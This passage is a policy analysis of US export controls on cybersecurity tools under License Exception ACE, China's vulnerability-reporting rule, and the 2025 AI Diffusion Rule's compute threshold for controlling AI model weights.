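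Under paragraph (c)(5), the last restriction in the section, ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows or has reason to know, at the time of export, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or information systems without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator. For example, ACE does not cover a sale if the seller can tell that the buyer plans to read, alter or block data on other people's systems without permission.

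The end-use restriction is in (c)(5), but paragraph (a) of the same section still cites it as (c)(4), as does BIS's explanation of the 2022 rule, and the older FAQs cite it as (c)(2). In the current text, (c)(4) is the restriction on private users in D:1 and D:5 countries. The mistake appears to have no legal effect, since (c)(5) contains the end-use restriction in full and expressly applies it to deemed exports.

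The limit applies to every recipient, including favored ones and governments outside group D, and has no exception for lawful hacking. For example, an American company might know that a German police force will use its tool to break into suspects' phones under a court order. Because the owners of the phones have not agreed, ACE, read literally, does not cover the sale, and the company would need a license or another license exception.

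The limit may be weaker for surveillance systems. A telephone company that installs one on its own network is the network's operator, and the text requires authorization only from the owner, operator or administrator. The parenthesis at the end of (c)(5) extends the limit to the information within a system, so a lawyer could argue that the people whose messages the surveillance system searches must also agree. BIS has not settled the point in the rule or the FAQs.

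Several commenters asked what "reason to know" meant and whether it was stricter than the "knowledge" standard elsewhere in the EAR. BIS replied in the Federal Register that the same definition applies. Some commenters also asked for guidelines on when a seller should suspect unauthorized surveillance. BIS referred them to its general "Know Your Customer" guidance and declined to write guidance for the sector, which left small security companies with little help on the hardest judgment in the section.

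### Five exports of one tool

Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing tool that contains no encryption and falls under 4D004. It receives five orders, and nothing suggests that any buyer means to attack other people's systems.

Suppose a private engineering firm in Munich wants to test its network. Germany is in neither Country Group D nor Country Group E, so the seller can ship to the firm under ACE. The seller does not have to ask who owns the firm, because ACE would also cover a sale to the German government.

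A bank in Shanghai places the same order. China is in D:1 and D:5, but the bank is a favored recipient and the tool is in Category 4, so ACE covers the sale whether or not the state owns the bank. If the bank then transfers the tool to another user in China, even as a loan, that transfer must also satisfy the section.

If a private security firm in Shenzhen wants to buy the tool to improve its own defenses, ACE does not cover the sale, and the American company has to apply for a license. BIS says in its FAQs that a general wish to improve security does not qualify a customer in a D:1 or D:5 country for the disclosure and incident response relief. BIS was apparently more willing to trust an engineer from Shenzhen who works at the American company's office in Boston. Showing her the tool's source code is a deemed export to China, but ACE covers it unless she is acting for the Chinese government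 or the company expects misuse.

If a Saudi telephone company that is 60 percent state-owned orders a copy, the sale needs a license, because a utility above the 25 percent threshold is a government end user. If the state held only 20 percent and could not appoint most of the board, the company would usually count as private. ACE would then cover the sale, because Saudi Arabia is in neither D:1 nor D:5. In Vietnam, which is in D:1, the sale would need a license at either level of state ownership.

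The last order comes from a self-employed consultant who tests systems for a ministry in Pakistan. Because he acts on the ministry's behalf, he is a government end user, and the sale needs a license. If he had no government clients, he would be a private user in a country outside D:1 and D:5, and ACE would cover the sale.

The rule is less clear if the consultant says he wants the tool for a different, private client. The definition covers people who "are acting" for a government, which suggests that the task matters. A related answer in the FAQs suggests a stricter reading. In that example, an American plans to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country and learns that officials will attend with technical experts who are known to advise their government. BIS treats both the officials and the experts as government end users. The American can use ACE to release controlled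 tools and information to the partner's own security staff, but would need a license to release them to the officials or experts. An exporter who follows that answer would probably treat the consultant as a government end user whatever the job.

### BIS's estimates of the cost

BIS forecast 170 license applications a year, based partly on 2020 export filings for existing control-list entries. Those filings showed 980 shipments worth $39.1 million. Of these, 120, worth about $1.9 million, went to D:1 or D:5 countries, and none went to group E. BIS counted all 120 as needing a license.

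That figure is only approximate. The filings use broad entries such as 5A001, which covers much ordinary telecommunications equipment, so many of the 980 shipments may not have been cybersecurity items. BIS also sorted the shipments by country alone, so some of the 120 may have gone to banks or US subsidiaries that ACE would cover, and some of the other 860 may have gone to government bodies in places like Saudi Arabia and would need a license.

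For the new entries, BIS relied much more on assumptions. It multiplied US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services by the share of all US exports that need a license, 12.1 percent, and got $6.7 billion. At an assumed $40,000 per shipment, that is about 168,000 shipments. BIS then assumed that 0.6 percent of them, or 1,010, would be newly controlled items that ACE covers, and that 0.03 percent, or 50, would need a license. The forecast that ACE would cover 95 percent of shipments under the new entries follows directly from these two percentages. BIS did not justify either one in the final rule, though it said it had consulted its technical advisory committees on the cost estimate.

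BIS estimated that the 170 applications would take 29.6 minutes each at $30 an hour, for a total of $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate and argued that the rule's complexity would raise compliance costs. BIS replied in the Federal Register that nobody had supplied data to support the claim.

BIS's reply was accurate but did not address the objection, because BIS had counted only the time spent filling in license applications. It had left out the time spent working out whether ACE applies, which every exporter of a listed tool has to do, including those that end up not needing a license.

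In its July 2026 Federal Register rule on the Emirates, BIS put the average paperwork burden for license exceptions at 1.5 hours per submission. If checking each of the 1,870 shipments that BIS expected ACE to cover took that long, the cost at $30 an hour would be about $84,000 a year, more than 30 times BIS's annual estimate. The comparison is loose, since ACE does not require a submission and repeat customers would take less time to check. Even so, $84,000 is a small sum for a whole industry. A company that needed a lawyer to trace the ownership of one foreign telephone company could spend more than BIS's annual estimate on a single sale.

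Lawyers disagreed about how useful the exception would be. DLA Piper wrote in November 2021 that ACE depended heavily on the facts of each case and would help only a narrow subset of transactions. Arnold & Porter expected in June 2022 that ACE would permit exports in most circumstances and that the rule would have little effect on most companies' daily business. The text supports Arnold & Porter on breadth, since ACE covers private buyers in most of the world and government buyers outside group D. DLA Piper was right that whether ACE applies often depends on facts about the buyer. Arnold & Porter also warned of harmful delays for companies that have just been attacked and have little time to check whether an outside expert has government clients.

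### Use and enforcement since 2022

The US government can count some of these exports because *New BIS License Type C64* (2022) gave ACE its own code, C64, in the Automated Export System, where companies file details of their shipments. An exporter that uses a license exception in a filing certifies that it has met the conditions. The government can compare the code with the item and the destination, but the notice does not require evidence that a buyer is a bank or that the state owns less than 25 percent of a telephone company.

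Neither the notice nor the 2022 rule reports how many companies have used ACE, how many license applications BIS has received for these tools, how many it has refused, or whether it has penalized anyone for misusing the exception. The figure of 170 applications a year was a forecast, which could be checked against the C64 filings and BIS's licensing records. It is also unclear whether exporters correctly identify people who work for group D governments. Shipment counts would not reveal this, because a company deceived by a buyer would enter the same code as one that had checked properly.

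## The carve-outs for vulnerability disclosure and incident response

Most private companies in China cannot receive a listed hacking tool under ACE, but a company that is fixing a flaw or responding to an attack sometimes can. Fixing a flaw often requires someone to explain how to exploit it. A researcher who finds one in a foreign company's router has to describe it to the company, whose engineers may need to reproduce the attack before they can write a patch. BIS relaxed the 2021 rule for this kind of work in two places. Note 1 to ECCN 4E001 removes technology from the control list when people share it for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. ACE gives narrower relief for tools, which stay on the list.

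### Who has to fix the problem

Note 1 and ACE use the same two terms, which BIS added to the EAR's definitions in October 2021. "Vulnerability disclosure" is the process of "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with," people or organizations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation," in order to resolve the vulnerability. "Cyber incident response" is the process of exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people or organizations with the same responsibility, to address the incident.

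Both the recipient and the purpose therefore have to fit. BIS's FAQs give examples of recipients who may qualify, including network administrators, product developers, corporate security teams, computer emergency response teams, and organizers of bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. These people qualify because of the job they are doing, whereas a bank gets favored treatment under ACE simply because it is a bank. A router company's engineers meet the definition when someone tells them about a flaw in their router, but probably not when a researcher, out of general interest, sends them notes on attacking another company's phone.

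Training is harder to classify because an exporter has to consider who the trainees are, why they want the training, what they will receive and what they will do with it. BIS says that the relief can cover exercises in which one team attacks a network so that another can find and fix its weak points, but not teaching a foreign organization to exploit a particular flaw in support of offensive operations. A penetration-testing course that a university offers to the general public is outside the EAR.

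### Technology and tools

| | Note 1 to ECCN 4E001 | Relief in ACE |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Technology under 4E001.a and 4E001.c | Other listed items, such as 4D004 software |
| Legal effect | The technology is off the list for that exchange, and usually EAR99 | The item stays on the list, but the exporter can ship it without a license |
| Private company in China | Yes | Yes |
| Government body in group D | Yes | No, apart from the narrow relief for countries that are also in A:6 |
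| Iran or Cuba | Off the list, but embargo rules still apply | No |

An exporter who relies on Note 1 does not need ACE, because the technology is not a cybersecurity item in that exchange. BIS can still ask for evidence that the exchange met the definition. It added a second note to 4E001 to preserve that power, but said it did not intend to create new compliance duties.

Paragraph (c)(4)(ii) of ACE lifts the restriction on private users in D:1 and D:5 countries for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Private users in other countries outside group E do not need this relief. Unlike the favored treatment for banks, the paragraph is not limited to Category 4 tools. Read literally, it could cover a nationwide surveillance system, although patching a flaw is unlikely to require one.

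Under paragraph (c)(3) in the eCFR, the limits on embargoed destinations and on government end users "also apply to activities" related to disclosure and incident response. BIS may not have needed this paragraph, since (c)(4)(ii) lifts only the restriction on private users. But it rules out any argument that a defensive purpose makes ACE available for a ministry in a group D country.

The two forms of relief are easy to confuse, partly because of how BIS worded its FAQs. BIS explained in the October 2021 rule that Note 1 applies whatever the type of end user, and that the restrictions in ACE do not affect it. In the FAQs, BIS writes that exports to government end users in group D countries require a license even when the purpose is disclosure or incident response. Given the 2021 rule, that answer applies to tools and other items that are still on the list, although read alone it would seem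 to stop a researcher from explaining an exploit to a foreign government's response team.

### A flawed router

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made by a private company in Hangzhou. She wants to send the company a description of the flaw, working exploit code, and unpublished notes on how she developed the exploit. The description is not on the control list, and BIS treats the exploit as EAR99. The notes would normally fall under 4E001.c, but Note 1 excludes them because she is sharing them with the company that has to fix the router. She needs no license for any of the three, even if she and the company agree never to publish the details. BIS's FAQs give the same answer for a vendor "outside the U.S.", without excluding China. She might need a license if the company were on the Entity List, since that list can require one even for EAR99 items.

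The company's engineers then ask for the tool she used to deliver the exploit. The tool has no encryption and falls under 4D004. Note 1 does not exempt it, because the note covers only technology. The company is a private user in a D:1 country and is not a favored recipient, so ACE is available only if the export counts as disclosure or incident response. The export qualifies if the engineers need the tool to reproduce the attack and test their patch. BIS says that ACE covers 4D004 software for this purpose, and it lists product developers among its examples of people responsible for fixing flaws.

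A general aim of making future products safer does not qualify, so the researcher would need a license. BIS reasons in its FAQs that many private organizations are not responsible for fixing a vulnerability and that not every export is relevant to fixing one. In practice, fixing a vulnerability and making future products safer can overlap. The text of ACE does not require the company to delete the tool once the patch is ready, but a new use could count as a transfer that needs authorization.

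Suppose attackers use the flaw against hospitals in Jordan, and Jordan's national response team asks for the same tool. Jordan is in group D and not in A:6, and the team is a government end user, so ACE is unavailable. Under (c)(3), the emergency makes no difference. The researcher must apply for a license before sending the tool, but she can send the team the exploit and her notes. Under the text of Note 1, she could also share technology for building the delivery tool if the team needed it to stop the attack. She could also run the tool herself from a server in the United States, which BIS does not consider an export.

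The result is odd because she can freely send the exploit that actually breaks into the routers. This hurts response teams in countries like Jordan, who may have to wait for a license when they have the least time.

### Objections about prevention and bug bounties

When BIS asked for comments on the 2021 rule, a couple of commenters argued that the definitions were too narrow because researchers often share information unrelated to fixing a particular flaw. Researchers may also share details that are useful but not strictly "necessary," or that help prevent an attack. One commenter suggested that BIS either state in its FAQs that the relief covers routine sharing of exploits for security purposes or widen the definition of fundamental research to include such sharing.

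BIS replied in the Federal Register that the control list never covered much of this sharing. Describing how attackers operate, or warning that a product has a flaw, does not require a license. BIS left the definitions unchanged and promised more guidance.

That reply covers most of the information that security teams exchange, but not all of it. Suppose two researchers at different companies exchange unpublished methods for developing exploits to understand the subject better. The methods can fall under 4E001.c, and neither researcher is responsible for fixing anything. BIS confirms in its FAQs that the relief does not apply when the recipient lacks that responsibility. If the recipient works for a private company in Germany, ACE covers the exchange anyway. If she works for one in China, the sender usually needs a license, unless the two intend to publish and the work qualifies as fundamental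 research.

BIS moved slightly toward the commenters in its FAQs, under which training can qualify if it aims at "keeping malicious cyber incidents from happening." But the definitions do not mention prevention, and the FAQs do not change the text of the regulation, so a cautious exporter might hesitate to rely on this guidance.

One company told BIS that having to check researchers' government ties would "chill cross-border collaboration," including with bug-bounty hunters. BIS believed the restriction on people who act for governments would not unduly affect legitimate work, and kept it.

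BIS was right that most bug-bounty exchanges need no such check. A researcher in Hangzhou who reports a flaw to a company in California sends information into the United States, so her report is not a US export. The company can thank her, pay her and tell her the patch works without releasing controlled technology. An issue arises only if the company sends her something on the control list, such as unpublished notes on turning her discovery into a more reliable exploit.

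But in that case the objection is stronger than BIS acknowledged. BIS's examples of qualifying recipients include the organizers of bug bounties but not the researchers who enter them, and its FAQs require the recipient to be responsible for the repair, which an independent researcher usually is not. The company could argue that its reply is part of the same process of "analyzing" the flaw, since the company has to fix it, but BIS has not endorsed that reading. Without it, a reply containing controlled technology would need a license if the researcher lived in China, even if she had no government ties.

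This matters because many of the leading researchers are Chinese. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that Chinese teams and individuals had dominated major hacking competitions and corporate bounty programs for at least a decade, until China stopped them from attending competitions abroad in 2018. A company that finds the rule confusing may tell them less. Neither the commenter nor BIS offered any measure of how often that happens.

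### China's duty to report flaws

Seven weeks before BIS published ACE, China brought into force a rule that affects what happens to the Boston researcher's report. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarizes the rule as placing duties on providers of network products "upon discovering or being informed of" a flaw, so a warning from an outsider is enough to trigger them. The provider must report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The rule was still part of Chinese cybersecurity law when *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed it.

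Accounts differ on which companies must report flaws. The Atlantic Council describes a duty on Chinese providers. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes a wider duty on companies doing business in China, covering flaws in products they use as well as those they make. It identifies a handful of foreign companies on a list of firms submitting flaws in their own industrial products. It also cites a report that regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a logging program that Alibaba did not make.

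The Chinese rule also restricts what researchers can publish. They may not release details of a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates an exploit. Coordinating with the owner also alerts the ministry, because the owner must then report the flaw.

US rules allow the Boston researcher to disclose the flaw to the private company in Hangzhou, but Chinese rules require the company to tell the government about it within 48 hours.

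### Where the reports go

The ministry does not publish the reports it receives. Cary and Del Rosso found that the rule requires it to share them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team. CNCERT/CC has its own vulnerability database and passes reports to its partners. These include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and a Chinese military contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

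Cary told The Record that it was as if US companies had to report flaws to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the government then told the CIA and the National Security Agency to work with CISA on its database.

This is good evidence that an intelligence service can obtain the reports, but weaker evidence that it uses them in attacks. Cary and Del Rosso used published rules and membership lists to trace the route, but they could not see inside the ministry's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number. They also acknowledge that security companies with access to the reports could learn to detect attacks before a patch exists.

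Other findings support the possibility of offensive use. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the security company Recorded Future showed in 2017 that the operators of an MSS-run database had probably held back serious flaws while hackers used them. This predated the reporting duty and involved a different database, to which companies contributed voluntarily. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and called this a "likely" result of the new rule. It had less than a year of data, which Cary and Del Rosso say is too little to establish a trend. In *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded more firmly that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the Chinese government. None of these findings traces a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack.

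Manufacturers also seem to get little in return. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. It would normally publish a flaw once the manufacturer had released a patch, so Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry is not passing reports on to manufacturers. At least one foreign company told them that it received no reports from the ministry about its own products, while reports from China had fallen sharply. The inference is plausible, but slow patching or bureaucratic problems could explain some of the drop in published flaws.

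### Private recipients with a duty to inform the government

The Chinese rule does not bypass any US control on the researcher's notes, because Note 1 does not exclude government recipients. An American could send the same notes directly to CNCERT/CC, provided the purpose was to get the flaw fixed. BIS may have accepted this because the company would otherwise not learn of a flaw that attackers might find on their own, and American customers may own the same router.

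The risk depends partly on how quickly the company patches the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that vendors took nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, if a company informed the ministry on the second day, the ministry would know about the flaw about a week before the patch was available. Customers who were slow to install the patch would be exposed for longer. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Chinese companies.

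A restriction on recipients is more useful for the 4D004 tool. The Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws, but published accounts of it mention no requirement to hand over the software a foreign researcher used to demonstrate one. ACE would not allow the Hangzhou company to pass the tool to the MSS, so US law still separates the company from its government, at least on paper. But Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* notes that other Chinese laws oblige companies to support state security, and a company facing a direct order is unlikely to put US export rules first.

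Treating every company with a reporting duty as acting on behalf of the Chinese government would make little sense, because almost no technology company in China would then count as private and the relief for private users there would mean very little. The limit on unauthorized use does not clearly apply either, since an exporter may know that the ministry will hear about the flaw without knowing that anyone will use the tool to attack other people's systems. BIS did not mention the Chinese rule when it explained the interim and final versions of ACE, so exporters have to reach these conclusions themselves.

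Some companies have closer ties to the MSS. Cary and Del Rosso found 151 that had joined the support program of its vulnerability database. They calculated from the program's entry requirements that these companies must employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Recorded Future reports that the companies receive money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts in return. A company that agrees to find flaws for an intelligence service looks much more like someone acting on a government's behalf than a router maker that files a compulsory report does. The companies' names were public in 2023, so an American exporter could have checked whether a customer was among them before sending it a tool.

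BIS could also add more Chinese companies to the Entity List, but those companies might then report fewer flaws to foreign vendors. Cary and Del Rosso cite the Atlantic Council's finding that US restrictions significantly reduced the number of flaws reported by listed companies. That drop came before China's own rule took effect.

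## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: a compute threshold for model weights

Under ACE, whether an American company needs a license to sell a listed hacking tool depends on who the buyer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first US export control on AI model weights in January 2025. This control applied to a model only if its developer had used more than a set amount of computing to train it.

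Most of the rule's 41 pages dealt with exports of advanced chips. The rule controlled model weights through a new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091. BIS controlled weights because they are the part of a model hardest for a foreign government to replace. A model's architecture is often public or open to reverse engineering, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training.

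BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could support powerful offensive cyber operations, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. The entry did not mention any of these abilities.

### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of an AI model, meaning any values it learned in training, if the training took 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of training data.

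BIS required a license to send these weights to any country. It also claimed jurisdiction over many models that foreign companies trained abroad. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to US export rules, the weights became subject to the EAR too, and the company would have needed authorization from BIS to send them to another country. BIS reasoned that nobody could do that much training without such chips.

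The rule placed no new limits on hosted access. A company in Shanghai that could not receive the weights could still have sent prompts to the model if the developer accepted it as a customer. This was a large omission for a model that can write exploits, even though the provider keeps some control over hosted use.

### What it takes to reach 10^26 operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 10^26 / (6 × parameters) tokens.

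A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. With 1 trillion parameters, it crosses the threshold at 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12), or about 17 trillion training tokens. Many newer models are "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion tokens, even if it had more than a trillion parameters in total.

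| Parameters used for each token | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | about 17 trillion |
| 400 billion | about 42 trillion |
| 100 billion | about 167 trillion |
| 49 billion | about 340 trillion |

For comparison, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens would use twice the threshold for the dense trillion-parameter model and about a tenth of it for the model with 49 billion active parameters.

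The formula works best for ordinary training on text. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and generating those attempts can also take a lot of computing. BIS did not explain whether the operations used to generate them counted as training or as preparing data.

### Open weights and the rising floor

BIS excluded open-weight models from 4E091, regardless of how much computing went into training them. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now." For example, small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies had built leading translation products on them. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

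Because of the exclusion, an American developer could have posted the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on a public website without a license. Oddly, it would have needed a license to send the same weights to a hospital chain in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

Harithas (2025), in an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that the rule might encourage developers to turn to open source as an "escape hatch." *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized BIS for setting out to control weights and then exempting most of them. Most models probably were exempt, but BIS was only trying to control the frontier. Few American developers were likely to publish the weights of their best model just to avoid a license, because a company that sells access to its model would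 lose much of that business. Harithas was more concerned about countries outside the inner circle of US allies, which he expected to drift slowly away from US control.

BIS also wanted the control to loosen as open models improved. It said it would not require a license for a closed model less powerful than the best open one, since anyone seeking a dangerous model could download the open one. But the note in the entry compared training operations, exempting a closed model if its developer had used fewer than would be needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

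These two versions can lead to different results. Suppose a developer can match the best open model with 10^25 operations, and a less efficient company uses 3 × 10^26 to train a closed model that scores worse. The closed model needs no license under BIS's explanation, but it does need one under the wording of the note, because the company used far more operations than are needed to match the open model.

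The floor might not have risen much either. If developers keep getting the same performance from less computing, the number of operations "needed" to match the best open model can stay below 10^26 even as open models improve. BIS could have addressed this through guidance, and exporters could have asked BIS to classify their models, but BIS stopped enforcing the rule before the question arose.

A separate problem is that the benchmarks measured general ability, not hacking skill. A closed model with middling overall scores could have been exempt even if it was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and an open model with the same strengths would not have raised the threshold for control.

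A further test applied to closed models built on open ones. According to BIS, a company could add up to 2 × 10^25 operations of its own training, or 25 percent of the operations used for the floor, whichever was higher. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the fixed amount as 2.5 × 10^25 and bases the percentage on total training.

Either figure allowed a lot of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company could therefore have taken a large open model, privately trained it to write exploits with several times the computing used for V3's main training, and exported the result without a license under 4E091.

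### Recipients above the threshold

BIS had to know who would receive the weights of a model above the threshold. It sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Sending the weights of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No license for companies headquartered in tier 1 that meet the security conditions |
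| 2 | All other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel and Mexico | License required and presumed refused, except for facilities of tier 1 companies that meet the security conditions |
| 3 | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, Iran and Russia | License required and presumed refused, even for tier 1 companies |

A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), provided the relief for tier 1 companies and was the only exception available for these weights. Companies could apply for a license for exports AIA did not cover. BIS wrote at one point that it would presume denial for every application, but in its more detailed explanation it wrote that it would presume approval for tier 1 destinations.

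Eligibility for AIA depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. A French company could have received the weights at its data center in São Paulo, but a Brazilian company's subsidiary in Paris could not have used the exception. ACE is looser in this respect. A private Chinese company's Berlin branch can qualify to receive a hacking tool under ACE, but it could not have received model weights under AIA.

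Unlike ACE, AIA also had security conditions. Perkins Coie lists baseline protection for chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity measures, and personnel security. BIS gave recipients until January 2026 to put these in place. A bank that buys a penetration-testing tool under ACE does not have to show that it can keep the tool safe. BIS had good reason to require more for weights, since a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

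In other ways, AIA sorted recipients more coarsely than ACE. It treated a German defense contractor the same as a German hospital, and it gave a bank in Shanghai no relief for being a bank. It also had nothing like ACE's relief for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. If hackers had attacked Brazil's power companies, the companies' defenders could have used a covered model through hosted access, but an American developer would have needed a license to give them a copy.

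Many researchers at AI companies in the United States are foreign citizens, so the rule would have disrupted those companies without some relief for employees. BIS therefore did not require licenses for deemed exports to people employed by companies headquartered in tier 1. Perkins Coie describes this relief as limited to "permanent regular employees," which would exclude many contractors. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a laboratory in San Francisco could have worked with the weights there, but sending a copy to her in Beijing would still have been an ordinary export to China.

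BIS also expected cloud companies to consider who owned their customers. Suppose an American cloud company trained a covered model for the US subsidiary of an Indian firm. Handing the weights to the subsidiary inside the United States would not be an export. But BIS listed the arrangement as a "red flag" because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

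The compute threshold therefore determined which models needed this scrutiny, and the recipient's headquarters, location and security largely determined the outcome. ACE differs mainly in how it selects the items it covers, starting from tools specially designed for tasks such as delivering intrusion software.

### The case for counting operations

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It argued that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of training data and compute. Researchers disagreed about the best balance between parameters and data but generally agreed that, for a fixed architecture, more compute goes with better performance. BIS added that it would consider better measures if any appeared.

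The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to defend. Developers set a compute budget before they start training, so a company could have known months ahead whether its next model would need a license. A test of hacking skill can only be run on a model that is at least partly trained, and its result depends on how hard the testers try.

The operation count is also hard to dispute. Running at 40 percent of capacity, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations. A project that size leaves chip orders, electricity bills and computer logs, so a developer could not easily hide it or underestimate its size by a factor of ten. Two engineers with the same logs would probably calculate similar totals, but they might disagree about whether a security product is "specially designed" to deliver intrusion software.

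BIS chose 10^26 in particular because it thought that controlling the weights of models below that level would be ineffective. Companies around the world already stored those weights, and foreign developers offered similar models. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier, but BIS published no measurements to support that forecast.

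The same number had appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended such thresholds as an initial filter, because regulators can measure compute early and outsiders can verify it. It also called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and advised against using it alone to choose safeguards. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. Both papers came out before reasoning models, which rely heavily on later stages of training, became common.

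### Compute as a measure of hacking skill

The rule itself contains some evidence against using compute as a measure of capability. BIS explained that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because their developers had proprietary methods that produced more advanced capabilities from the same amount of compute. If so, a well-made model below the threshold can outperform a poorly made one above it.

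On 20 January 2025, days after the rule was issued, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest closed models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. The tests did not measure hacking. V3's main training had used about a thirtieth of the threshold compute, and the extra training for R1 added relatively little. The rule did not apply to R1 because DeepSeek had published the weights, but a company that used the same method and kept its weights private would also have been far below 10^26 operations.

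R1 also showed how much developers can gain from post-training, the training done after the main run. Much of it uses tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. This method probably suits hacking well, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. A developer could train one copy of a model to write exploits and another to tutor children in mathematics, and both might have nearly the same operation count.

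The research group Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's greater emphasis on post-training. GPT-5 was nevertheless much better at programming, a skill closely related to hacking. If Epoch is right, ranking the two models by compute would put them in the wrong order for that skill. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and Epoch's estimate does not show that GPT-5 fell below 10^26 operations.

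There are no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders cannot check how well compute tracks their hacking ability or whether the 2025 threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department restricted in June, may well have exceeded 10^26 operations, in which case the threshold would have covered them. The lack of public estimates would not prevent enforcement, because BIS could ask developers for their records.

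A developer could also use a large model to train a smaller one. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in the United States, and uses it to write thousands of worked examples of exploits. The company then trains a second model on those examples with 10^25 operations. The entry did not count the collection and curation of training data, so the control probably would not have covered the second model, even if it had learned much of the first one's skill.

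The threshold could also cover models with no cyber capability, because it applied to any AI model. A video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license for export to Brazil even if it could not write code.

Training compute above 10^26 operations is still fair evidence that a general-purpose language model can do many difficult things, probably including hacking. Compute below that threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe, and it is getting poorer as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine first than for deciding which ones need no control.

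### Non-enforcement in 2025, rescission in 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation."

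Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the department had only "initiated" a rescission with that announcement, and planned to formalize it in the Federal Register and follow it with a replacement rule. Many accounts nevertheless date the rescission to the announcement. The Federal Register's online record of the rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) links to a 2025 regulatory agenda entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion," which suggests that BIS regarded the work as unfinished.

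The formal step took another 18 months. Until then, the license requirement for covered weights remained in the regulations, and BIS could in principle have resumed enforcing it.

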